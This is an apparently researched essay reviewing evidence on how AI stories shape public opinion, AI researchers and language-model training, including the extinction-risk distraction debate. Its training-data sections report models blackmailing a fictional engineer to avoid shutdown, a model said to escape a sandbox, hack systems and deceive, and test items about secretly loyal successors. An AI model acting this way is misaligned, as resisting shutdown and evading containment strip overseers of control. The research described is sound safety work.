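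The finding is also compatible with science fiction viewers' enthusiasm for AI in the Delaware survey, because a person can want more AI and still oppose autonomous weapons.

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed students a complete film, rather than just reminding them of one, and questioned them again about two weeks later. Of the 56 students in the final sample, 29 watched *Robot & Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief befriends the robot that looks after him. The others watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film from the same year about a man who says he has built a time machine.

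Students who had seen the robot film had a much clearer idea of what a care robot could do. The difference was a full point on a five-point scale, and almost as large two weeks later (0.97). But they were not significantly more willing to use such a robot at either point. Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect route, in which a clearer idea of the robot helps people see it as part of their own lives, which makes them more willing to use it. The film was assigned at random, but those later steps were not, so part of the pattern could come from students who already liked robots.

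With so few students, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on willingness. It also used a friendly robot, and the researchers acknowledge that a film about dangerous technology might have had the opposite result. Still, it is rare evidence that a film can change how people picture a machine for at least two weeks, even though it didn't show a change in how they judged it.

Appel and colleagues also describe earlier experiments on written stories. David Rapp and others found that readers used information from fiction to answer questions about the real world, but did this less when the story had a fantastic setting. People may therefore be more careful with science fiction than with a realistic novel. In another experiment, people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read an information leaflet about it did, so a story can evidently make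 a machine more agreeable as well as more frightening.

### Changing the words

Wording experiments are easier to run than film experiments and have larger samples. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, some participants read a sentence presenting AI as a way to make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, while others read a warning that mentioned dangers, disrupted lives and the possible end of humanity. Average support was 2.59 after the praise and 2.41 after the warning. The difference is 0.17 standard deviations, so a typical person who read the praise was more favourable than about 57% of those who read the warning. Neither sentence changed support significantly compared with no sentence.

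The effect is small, but the treatment was only a single sentence about the end of humanity, with no named source or argument. That is a poor proxy for a two-hour film or a year of headlines.

Names may matter even less. In an earlier test, Carpenter found that support for a campaign against autonomous weapons was the same whether she called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or described it neutrally. She concluded that people's fear of such weapons comes from the weapons themselves rather than the label.

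Hou and colleagues showed in 2026 that longer texts can have more effect. They tested whether people's views of AI could change in one sitting, and whether humanlike language made a difference. Their American participants answered questions, read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles, passed a comprehension test and answered questions again. Most read about language models or recommendation systems, either with or without humanlike descriptions. For instance, the humanlike version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on all but one outcome, for which it was inconclusive.

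Another 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had a much lower opinion of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if their opinion had changed than if it had not, a ratio known as a Bayes factor. Participants also had less confidence that testing could make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of about 37.

The evidence favoured little or no change, after reading the same articles, in whether people expected AI to replace human workers. It was inconclusive on whether their views about humans losing control of AI changed, which is surprising because they had just read several pages about catastrophe. The result on safety testing is less secure than the one on society, because participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading. There was no follow-up, so nobody knows whether the changes in opinion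 lasted.

These articles were arguments, not stories, although the project counts both as AI narratives. The experiment supports the claim that non-fiction can change opinions of AI, at least briefly, but it isn't evidence about the effect of fiction such as The Terminator. There is a separate dispute about whether such warnings also distract people from present harms.

An explanation can have the opposite effect. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a test of several definitions of AI, after which 21% of participants said their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions helped people see that AI detects patterns in data and made them less inclined to think of it as conscious. These results concern what people think AI is, which may be easier to change than whether they approve of it.

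What people hear about an AI system can also affect how they experience it. In 2023 Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab gave 310 people one of three invented descriptions of a mental health chatbot before they used it: that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. People who expected a caring chatbot found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. A lifetime of films might have a similar effect, but the experiment only tested descriptions of the chatbot people were about to use. Film viewers would first have to see that chatbot as the same sort of thing as a fictional AI like HAL.

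### News and first-hand experience

Fiction is only one of the places where people learn about AI. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes published between 2011 and 2025. People who were familiar with AI or had practical experience of it generally viewed it more favourably and trusted it more. For example, people who had used automated features in cars were more willing to accept self-driving cars. People who often encountered science news also had greater trust in AI, while some studies suggested that negative or exaggerated portrayals in popular media could increase concern.

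The review does not rank these influences. Most of the studies were surveys, so it is again hard to tell cause from effect, since people who like AI are more likely to try it. Experience does not always reassure people, and some research found that those who knew a task well were less willing to let AI take it over. The review may also have missed studies of films, because its search terms covered public opinion and trust, not fiction.

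Still, there is better evidence that news changes opinions of AI than that science fiction does. In Brewer and colleagues' survey, people who followed technology news almost every day became about 0.3 points more favourable to AI over six months, on the scale from 0 to 4, than those who rarely followed it. The researchers attribute this to the tone of the coverage. In the news they analysed from that period, 55% of items presented AI as progress and 33% as a danger out of control. However, an interest in technology could lead people both to follow the news and to become more favourable to AI, and the researchers could not test for this by assigning people to read newspapers for six months.

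Coverage of chatbots has been fairly positive too, at least in medicine. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about language models and health from the two years after ChatGPT's release. The tone was generally favourable and became more so. The material contained little discussion of risks and rarely explained how the models generate text. Someone who followed only this coverage would be more likely to expect too much of AI than to fear it.

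The public has not simply adopted this tone. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found mixed opinions about AI's risks and benefits, much as in its 2022 survey. The Ipsos survey found that most people in Britain were nervous about products that use AI. Even in 2020, when most of the coverage was positive, more Americans in Brewer and colleagues' survey spontaneously described AI as a danger (13%) than as progress (9%).

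Frequent viewers of science fiction were no more likely than others to describe AI as a danger, which suggests that fiction doesn't explain why the public is wary when coverage is cheerful. People who followed technology news were more likely to describe AI both as a danger and as progress. There are also simpler explanations for the public's wariness. People may give more weight to a possible loss than to a possible gain, and a report that AI will make a company more efficient is good news mainly for those who expect to keep their jobs.

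### What is left for fiction to explain

In 2019 hardly anyone had used a machine that could hold a long conversation on any subject, so respondents asked whether AI might become the perfect friend had little to go on except stories. Today many people can think of the chatbot they used that morning, and they could worry about work or privacy without having seen a film about AI.

Fiction may affect what people can imagine more than what they expect. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. None were studying science or technology, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The researchers asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and asked separately what they thought would happen.

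The students found it easy to imagine bad futures. Many mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror*, and about a third used a title as shorthand that they expected the interviewer to understand. Their descriptions of good futures were brief and vague. They mentioned better healthcare or safer jobs, but gave few details and cited hardly any films. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap". The students did not usually treat the films as forecasts, but they thought milder versions of the problems might be real.

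The interviews can't show that films created the gap. Disasters are easier to describe than contentment, so the students might have struggled to describe a happy future even if they had never seen a science fiction film. Still, the findings fit well with the *Robot & Frank* experiment, in which the film changed how clearly students pictured a care robot but had no measurable effect on whether they would use one.

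Fiction may also help explain some mistakes about what machines are. A quarter of the written answers in the British survey mentioned robots, as did about 29% of the Americans in 2020. In a small study that Biały and colleagues describe, 88% of visitors to an American state fair wrongly believed that surgical robots normally operate by themselves. In fact, surgeons control them. Films are a plausible source of that belief, but the word "robot" may be enough to suggest it. An experiment could separate the two explanations by describing the same equipment to some people as a surgical robot and to others as a remote-controlled instrument, and asking both groups who performs the surgery.

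## Whether stories influence AI researchers and the systems they train

The project claimed that the films and novels AI researchers grew up with affect their research. The Royal Society report called the influence of science fiction on the field "significant and distributed" and suggested that it might contribute to the field's lack of diversity. The evidence was a then-unpublished interview study by Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard.

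### What twenty researchers read

*What AI researchers read* (Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard, 2023) reports a pilot study in which twenty practising AI researchers in the UK were interviewed about what they read for pleasure. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard combined the answers with existing evidence and concluded that literature plays a role in what people research, why they enter the field, and how they form a community, explain their work, think about ethics, and imagine the societies their technology might produce.

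In *Tell me what you read (or watch)*, a post on an LSE blog, Dillon (2022) describes researchers who said fiction had influenced them. One interviewee named Isaac Asimov's robot stories as a key reason for wanting to become an expert in cognitive robotics. Another, who worked on network technology, said William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had fed into his team's research when it came out. The team already had its research ideas, but the book made them think about a cooler interface. A researcher in affective computing said Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of human behaviour.

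One researcher found Andrei Tarkovsky's films useful, alongside philosophers' writing, for thinking about ethical questions concerning minds. Another said that *Madame Bovary* had helped to cultivate an ethical self-consciousness. Many had to address *Frankenstein* or *The Terminator* when they explained their work to the public, either as an example or as a starting point for explaining how real AI differs. Researchers therefore need to know these stories even if they think them misleading.

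Shared reading also helps researchers get on with each other, but it may exclude people. One major British AI centre named two communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there took this as a sign that she ought to read them. Dillon suspects that most of the books that matter in the field are by white Anglo-American men.

The project claimed that portrayals of AI influence AI research, but several of these examples don't involve AI. Christie and Flaubert wrote about people, so a researcher learning from them is evidence only that literature can influence AI research.

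Twenty interviews can show that some researchers believe fiction influenced them, and in what ways, but not how common this is. People who agree to talk about their reading have a reason to look for connections with their work, and in hindsight a career can seem to have started with a favourite book. The admirer of Asimov might have gone into robotics anyway. Dillon says the six categories need further testing. In a 2022 mailing list thread, *artificial intelligence and science fiction*, Willard McCarty, the editor of the journal that published the study, praised its rigour but called its question "biographical". That seems right, because someone's reading may explain a good deal about that person without showing whether the field would have developed differently.

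### The missing survey

Nobody seems to have carried out the large survey of AI researchers that the project team called for in 2018. *Prof. Sarah Dillon*, Dillon's page on the Cambridge English faculty's website, lists publications up to 2027 but no such survey. The closest substitute is *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence*, for which Santos, Silva and colleagues asked 121 people about AI in reality and in science fiction. But they used a convenience sample and did not specifically survey AI researchers. Another small interview study, *Science Fiction in the Lives of Scientists and Engineers*, also ended with plans for a broader survey.

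Astronomers have better evidence on whether stories influence people in their field. For *Evidencing the Interaction Between Science Fiction Enthusiasm and Career Aspirations*, Stanway (2022) surveyed her research group at Warwick and then people attending the UK's National Astronomy Meeting. According to Universe Today's *Science Fiction was an Inspiration for Many Professional Astronomers*, 36 people answered at Warwick and 239 at the meeting, and 69% said science fiction had influenced their career and life choices.

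It would be easy to repeat a survey like this at an AI conference, although science fiction fans would probably be more likely to answer. Comparing AI researchers with people who took the same degrees but chose other work would be more informative. If the AI researchers had read no more science fiction as teenagers than the others, it would be hard to argue that the stories drew them to AI.

### What counts as influence

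In *On the influence of literature on science* (2018), Dillon had explained why there was so little evidence. Scholars have long maintained that literature and science influence each other, and Aldous Huxley wrote in 1963 that this "goes without saying". But G. S. Rousseau noted in a 1978 survey of the field that scholars had investigated only the influence of science on literature in any detail.

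She thinks literature rarely influences science directly, and that the usual examples are often apocryphal. Arthur C. Clarke, for instance, proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, not in a story, as people often say. In her view, fiction more often influences science indirectly, by affecting who joins a field, what its members talk about and which futures they consider.

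This is a sensible position, but "influence" can mean different things. A story may inspire a project without affecting its result. Clarke's fiction about a space elevator led the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky to spend six months with scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, trying to design a pulley that could haul things into space, but they failed.

A story may also supply a word, such as "robot", or an image for something that researchers would have worked on anyway. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, mentioned Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* when he predicted that machines would eventually take control. But he also gave reasons: machines would not die, could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and would soon surpass us. His argument doesn't depend on the novel, though the novel may have prompted it.

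It would be a much stronger claim to say that a story changed what researchers built or discovered. The *Neuromancer* interface might be an example if the team built it and would have designed it differently without the book, but Dillon reports only that they thought about it. None of the examples in her post clearly shows such a change. Inspiration could still matter a great deal if it affected enough researchers, because the problems they choose to work on get solved first.

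The 2018 report also recommended detailed studies of individual researchers, and there has been more progress on these. In *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) used the papers of Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, to argue that literature influenced his life and work. Dillon is writing a book on Turing's reading, especially in his last five years, which is also meant to show "how one can rigorously study influence". Papers from the time can show that someone read a book before having an idea, which an interview decades later cannot. But Simon and Turing were unusual people, so their reading is weak evidence of how stories affect the thousands of researchers working today.

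### Stories as training data

The 2018 report discussed how stories might affect AI by influencing people. Stories may now also affect large language models more directly, through the text used to train them. Developers first train such a model to predict text, using enormous collections that include novels, film plots, news and arguments about dangerous machines. They then turn it into a product that answers as an AI assistant. If much of the text about AI describes machines that deceive people or resist being switched off, the model may predict that an AI assistant does such things, and so do them itself. Researchers call this "self-fulfilling misalignment". An AI system is misaligned if it acts against the intentions or values its developers meant it to have.

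*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) was the first controlled study of this idea. It arose separately from the Cambridge narratives project. Geodesic Research, the organisation behind the study, has ties to Cambridge, and Radmard is also at the university, but the researchers credit their interest to essays by Alex Turner, Joe Carlsmith and two pseudonymous writers, nostalgebraist and Janus.

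They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each model trained on about 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of better material. The researchers varied only the text about AI:

- One model had ordinary text, with whatever it happened to contain about AI.
- For another, they used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, including evil machines such as HAL 9000. This affected about 9% of the web text, which they replaced with other text.
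- A third had ordinary text plus documents in which AIs behave badly, making up about 1% of the total.
- The last had ordinary text plus the same proportion of documents in which AIs behave well.

Other language models wrote the added documents, nearly 15 million in all. Some were science fiction passages or film plots, but others imitated research papers, news articles, lectures and textbook chapters.

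To test the models, the researchers used 4,174 questions, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI is designing its successor. It can make the new system faithful to the developers' goals, or secretly loyal to its own. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, wrote the questions from texts on AI safety. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect extended to new situations. These are the shares of misaligned choices before any training as an assistant:

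| Text about AI | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had a large effect that carried over to the textbook questions, unlike the small effect of the bad documents. A model that chose at random would score about 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% with the bad documents may mean only that the model's choices became less consistent, not that it had learned to prefer misbehaviour. Less consistent choices can't explain the drop to 9% with the good documents.

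The model trained without text about AI made fewer misaligned choices on both sets of questions, which is better evidence that ordinary web text does some harm. But the researchers removed fiction, news and safety research together, so we can't tell which of them was responsible.

### What survived further training

After this first stage, companies train a model further on examples of good answers before releasing it, partly to make it safe. Tice and colleagues therefore gave all four models the same further training, using about 2.15 million example conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

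The model trained on good documents kept its advantage. When also instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still made misaligned choices on 34% of the questions from articles, compared with 9% for the one trained on good examples. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about bad AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if a model has already learned to represent it clearly. However, when they added the bad documents only late in the first stage, some of the harm lasted.

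Adding good examples to the training data worked much better than removing text about AI, so the results don't support simply deleting *The Terminator*. Many of the added examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. The Cambridge team also preferred adding new stories over controlling existing ones, though they were thinking of human readers.

In a further test, the researchers added fiction about virtuous AIs instead of the documents written to match the test scenarios, and it worked much less well. One collection consisted of rewritten classics, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a happy and steadfast AI companion. The other had 28,872 stories about a virtuous character identified only by a special symbol, and it helped somewhat when the researchers told the model to act as that character. They suggest that too much of the fiction is plot and scenery, or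 that such small models can't apply a lesson from an everyday story to a high-stakes decision.

The experiment shows that text about AI can change a model's choices, but it is weak evidence that novels and films do. This is partly because the targeted documents were far more concentrated than anything on the internet and often described almost the same decisions as the test.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. Their models were far less capable than the best ones, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting over a long task. Their further training was also simpler than what leading companies use. Training each model took about 20,000 hours on a powerful AI chip, which was too long for them to train several copies and measure how much the results varied by chance.

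### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests. In up to 96% of trials of one invented scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In a May 2026 post quoted by Euronews (2026), the company blamed this behavior on online writing that presents AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Teaching Claude Why* that the model had "most likely learned" the behavior through science fiction stories, according to the news report *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*.

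The published evidence for this is indirect. Anthropic compares two explanations in a shorter post, also titled *Teaching Claude why*. The later training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or the behaviour might have come from the first stage and not been removed by the later training. When researchers ran a smaller version of the later training, the behaviour decreased only slightly, and Anthropic now thinks the second explanation is largely right.

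This helps to locate the problem, but it doesn't show that science fiction caused it. A model could also have learned blackmail from novels and newspapers, which are full of people who use threats to protect themselves. To find out, researchers could train one model without stories about AI and another without stories about human blackmail, then give both the same test. Blaming science fiction is also more comfortable for a company than finding fault with its own training rewards, though Anthropic does admit that its safety training was inadequate.

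Anthropic's attempt to reduce blackmail is somewhat better evidence that stories matter. The company trained a model on fictional stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's "constitution", which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the material was unrelated to the blackmail scenario. But the model was trained on the stories and documents together, so the result doesn't show what the stories contributed.

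Training material without stories also reduced misaligned behaviour. On three tests, including one for blackmail, training on examples in which the model behaved well lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the examples to include the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%. Perhaps a good story helps for the same reason, by showing why a character refuses to do something. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the blackmail test.

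### How easily the effect disappears

A later study gives more reason to doubt that background documents alone determine how a model behaves. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 110 billion parameters, about sixteen times as many as in the earlier experiment. They invented a world in which an AI chooses ships for trading journeys. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of egalitarian rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. The study didn't use stories about AI, so it was not a direct replication of the earlier experiment.

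The researchers then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives conflicted in later tests, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit model chose profit 92% of the time. This supports the basic idea behind the earlier work, because the examples fit either motive and the documents determined which one each model followed.

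But the effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured the opposite motive, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values could easily have missed the change.

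The documents were also a poor way to teach rules that the later examples never demonstrated. They raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion parameters. The improvement was even smaller when the documents described the rules without showing anyone apply them.

If stories about AI work the same way, they affect a model's behaviour most where later training does not determine it, and a small amount of contrary training may override them. Baines and colleagues caution that the methods they tested may differ from those used by AI companies, which have published too little for outsiders to know.

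## The project's advice on communicating AI, and the dispute over distraction

The project team also gave advice to journalists, officials, scientists and others who talk about AI in public. The team based part of it on the second workshop's comparisons of AI with nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops and climate change.

### Three earlier technologies

The team also drew a lesson about fear from nuclear power. Their Royal Society report lists early attention to safety among the possible benefits of extreme fear. It is hard to know how far this applies to AI. People feared nuclear technology after it had destroyed two cities, and accidents at Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima gave them more reason to. Those accidents may have improved safety more than the stories did. AI has caused nothing comparable, as the team acknowledged. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala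 and colleagues, 2025) credits *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with affecting opinion and policy. Many people then alive remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Nobody remembers an AI catastrophe, so fear of AI may be easier to ignore and do less good.

Supporters of GM crops promised rice enriched with vitamin A and plants that could survive drought. Opponents asked who was developing the crops and who would benefit, and some worried about genes spreading between species. The team concluded that a technology can become a "lightning rod" for wider discontent, which can draw debate away from its actual risks and benefits. They thought AI was similar because companies play a large part in it.

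That comparison has held up well. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, more than 800 community groups in 49 US states are organising against data centres. They object to problems such as noise, water use and electricity bills, not to AI in the abstract. But wider discontent is harder to separate from actual risk in the case of AI, because control by a few companies or states may be one of the actual risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three kinds of AI risk concerned them most in the years to 2030. The centralisation of power came second, with 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks, with 26.8%.

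How people described climate change affected which solutions they proposed. Those who saw it as a technological problem proposed geoengineering, while those who saw it as an environmental problem proposed changes in politics, economics and behaviour. Scientists also found that terms such as "low confidence" meant different things to different audiences. Because many of the effects lay decades ahead, some people felt powerless or lost interest. The team concluded that trust in scientists and choice of words both matter, and that clear models of possible futures can help a debate. The Royal Society's *How we talk about AI and why it matters*, the notes of a 2020 workshop, repeats the points about trust and wording almost unchanged.

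Climate scientists can offer such models because they broadly agree on the physics, but AI researchers have no comparable agreement. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues point out that experts as prominent as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the danger that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong.

There is also some evidence against the idea that people ignore AI risks because they seem far off. In a March 2024 survey experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, researchers told some Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026 and others that it would arrive in 2030 or 2060. Those who expected it soon were not significantly more alarmed.

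### The advice, applied to a headline

The team wanted communicators to add to public narratives about AI rather than try to control them. It called control "neither achievable nor desirable". It advised communicators to make clear how confident anyone can be about a claim, to look for alternatives to the humanoid robot, such as the collective intelligence of an ant colony or a business, and to find stories in everyday uses of AI. It also wanted more kinds of people to take part, with help from networks such as Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI. Finally, it recommended that researchers meet the public in organised dialogues, which funders could pay for as part of large research grants.

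One of the team's examples was a series of citizens' juries on automated decisions, run by the RSA, a British charity. According to a footnote, DeepMind supported both the juries and the Royal Society's own lectures on AI. That doesn't make either of them biased, but members of the public who want to know who benefits from AI would probably want to know about this support.

Much of the advice consists of questions for the reader. One is how to create stories that generate "engagement and excitement without contributing to hype". This is the hardest part of the job, and the team leaves the question unanswered.

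An invented newspaper story illustrates the uses and limits of the project's advice. The revised version uses a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher saw a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites the same survey.

| Part of the story | Before | After |
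|---|---|---|
| Headline | Rise of the machines: AI will wipe us out, warns top scientist | Could human-level AI end in disaster? Typical researcher in survey says 5% chance |
| First sentence | Killer robots may soon turn on their makers. | The figure is a judgement, not a calculation, and experts disagree about it sharply. |
| Picture | The Terminator | Engineers testing a chatbot |
| People quoted | One famous scientist | Two researchers who disagree, and a call-centre worker who uses AI every day |

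The new version is more accurate, but not obviously more reassuring. Someone who would laugh at the Terminator may be quite disturbed to learn that specialists put the chance of such an outcome at one in twenty. The team often complains about exaggeration and fear together, as if correcting the first would also reduce the second, and here it might not. The call-centre worker is also a slightly awkward addition. She can explain how AI has changed her job, but she knows no more about extinction than most readers do, so her experience might deserve a separate article.

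### "False fears" and the forecast behind them

The team also suggested that scientists introduce the subject with familiar films and then explain what is implausible about them. It was easier in 2018 than it is now to say what is implausible, and to say which fears are the "false fears" the team warned about.

They argued that too much attention to implausible AI and humanoid robots could overshadow existing problems, such as biased decisions, threats to privacy and fragile digital infrastructure. People might reject useful technology, and governments might spend years regulating something that would never need it.

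The team judged these fears false largely because they forecast that the feared systems were "decades if not centuries away". In their discussion of climate change, they added that humanlike AI might never be possible. They cited no survey or study for either claim. Many experts would have agreed at the time, but Stuart Russell, who spoke at the third workshop, had been urging people to prepare for such systems since 2014.

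Eight years later, a single AI system can discuss almost any subject, write software and work for hours without supervision. In tests, models have blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. The research firm Engagious told American focus groups about an OpenAI model that had escaped its "sandbox", a closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). Engagious classed this behaviour, which would have sounded like a film plot in 2018, as an emerging problem rather than a future one.

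The forecast was partly right, since no AI has tried to conquer the world and a humanoid robot is still a poor picture of most AI. But the team's timescale was far too long for the abilities that make loss of control a serious question.

Some critics of AI narratives continued to make similar claims. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) said that all existing AI systems, including large language models, were undoubtedly specific to one domain. That is very hard to reconcile with what a single system can do in late 2026. Rehak also argued that AI systems have no agency, because people set their goals and the systems have no intentions of their own. Even if he is right that "agency" is the wrong word, a system can pursue a goal in a harmful way without having intentions in the full human sense.

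Even if the forecast had been correct, it would not have shown that the fears were false, because a distant danger can still be real. If preparing for it takes decades, it makes sense to start early. The nuclear case in the same report supports this. Stephen Cave, who co-wrote the report, also co-wrote *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019), which calls it a mistake to see near and distant risks as disconnected, because present policies and research can significantly affect what happens later.

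### Does talk of extinction serve the companies?

The dispute is older than the report. Baum (2016) quotes Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, who called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The dispute became much more heated in 2023, when leading scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Soon afterwards, the editors of *Nature* told people in an editorial to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

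Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the critics' argument from articles and interviews. Warnings of extinction make AI sound enormously powerful, which attracts investment. The warnings also give technology executives a leading part in policy discussions, where they can ask to regulate themselves. Companies can then talk about future dangers instead of the harm their products are doing, and politicians write laws for systems that don't exist yet. Meanwhile, bias, misinformation and privacy violations get less attention than they should.

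In Rehak's version, people who think of AI as an agent may forget the responsibility of the organisations that build, buy and use it. A benefits office that wrongly stopped somebody's payments, for example, could blame the AI. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* presents existential risk as a priority of wealthy people in the global North, although misinformation had already done damage in Kenya before language models existed.

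The claim about companies is plausible for some of them, but their interests differ. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, used the distraction argument, saying that current problems deserved full attention and that many predictions were speculative. According to the LessWrong post, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz are aligned with a $125 million political fund, and Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that opposes it. If warnings of catastrophe reliably helped the industry, we would expect its members to agree about them more.

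Marc Andreessen, a founder of that investment firm, has used the films against people who want caution. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared his manifesto with one text by people who fear extinction and one by critics of present harms, and found that he associates concern about AI with *Frankenstein* and the Terminator. An investor who opposes regulation benefits if the public thinks of AI risk as science fiction.

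Oldenburg and Papyshev still agree with the critics that talk of extinction shifts governance towards speculative, long-term risks. They compared three texts, which can show how the camps argue but not what governments did as a result.

Swoboda and colleagues found the distraction argument largely unsupported. They think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment. They also point out that California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes, and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They accept that there may be some trade-offs, since removing biased material from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent extinction. Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so he has an interest in this conclusion. The California example is easy to check, but it covers only one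 state.

### Price's low bar

Huw Price, the Leverhulme centre's founding director and a speaker at the third workshop, objected to how the critics dismiss the risk. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) starts from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, but managers overruled them, and seven people died. He then uses commercial aviation to suggest a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. With about 100,000 flights a day and, say, three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in ten million has a serious accident. Price thinks the risk from AI should be no higher than that, since an AI catastrophe could kill everyone. The 5% in the researchers' survey is about 500,000 times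 higher.

Price's rule also shows why we shouldn't dismiss a risk just because it resembles a film. The rule requires very good evidence before we ignore a danger as large as machines turning on us, and *The Terminator* is no evidence either way about whether they will. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* remarked that a scenario that is easy to describe vividly isn't necessarily the greatest risk. That is true, but it could still be a large one.

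An obvious objection is that anybody could then demand our attention by inventing a terrible enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Nobody can verify these guesses, but he doesn't need them to be accurate. On his terms, a critic could ignore the risk only by being almost certain that all the worried experts were badly wrong.

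The rule doesn't settle how to divide money and time between a possible catastrophe and harms that are already happening. *Nature*'s editors could accept it and still think that extinction gets too much attention. But they went beyond a disagreement about priorities when they called warnings about existential risk "fearmongering narratives" and contrasted them with "actual risks".

Talk of extinction could be justified and still draw attention away from other risks. Price himself wants people to work on both kinds of risk, which would be harder if the critics were right that such talk is a distraction.

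### Testing the claim

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They recruited all participants through the survey platform Prolific, in samples balanced for gender and political ideology.

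The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five headlines and short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A fourth group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in writing style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

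The headlines about existential risk had some effect. In the first and third experiments, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 5. If the distraction argument were right, they should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms. This table shows the changes in those ratings:

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
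|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happened (1–10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

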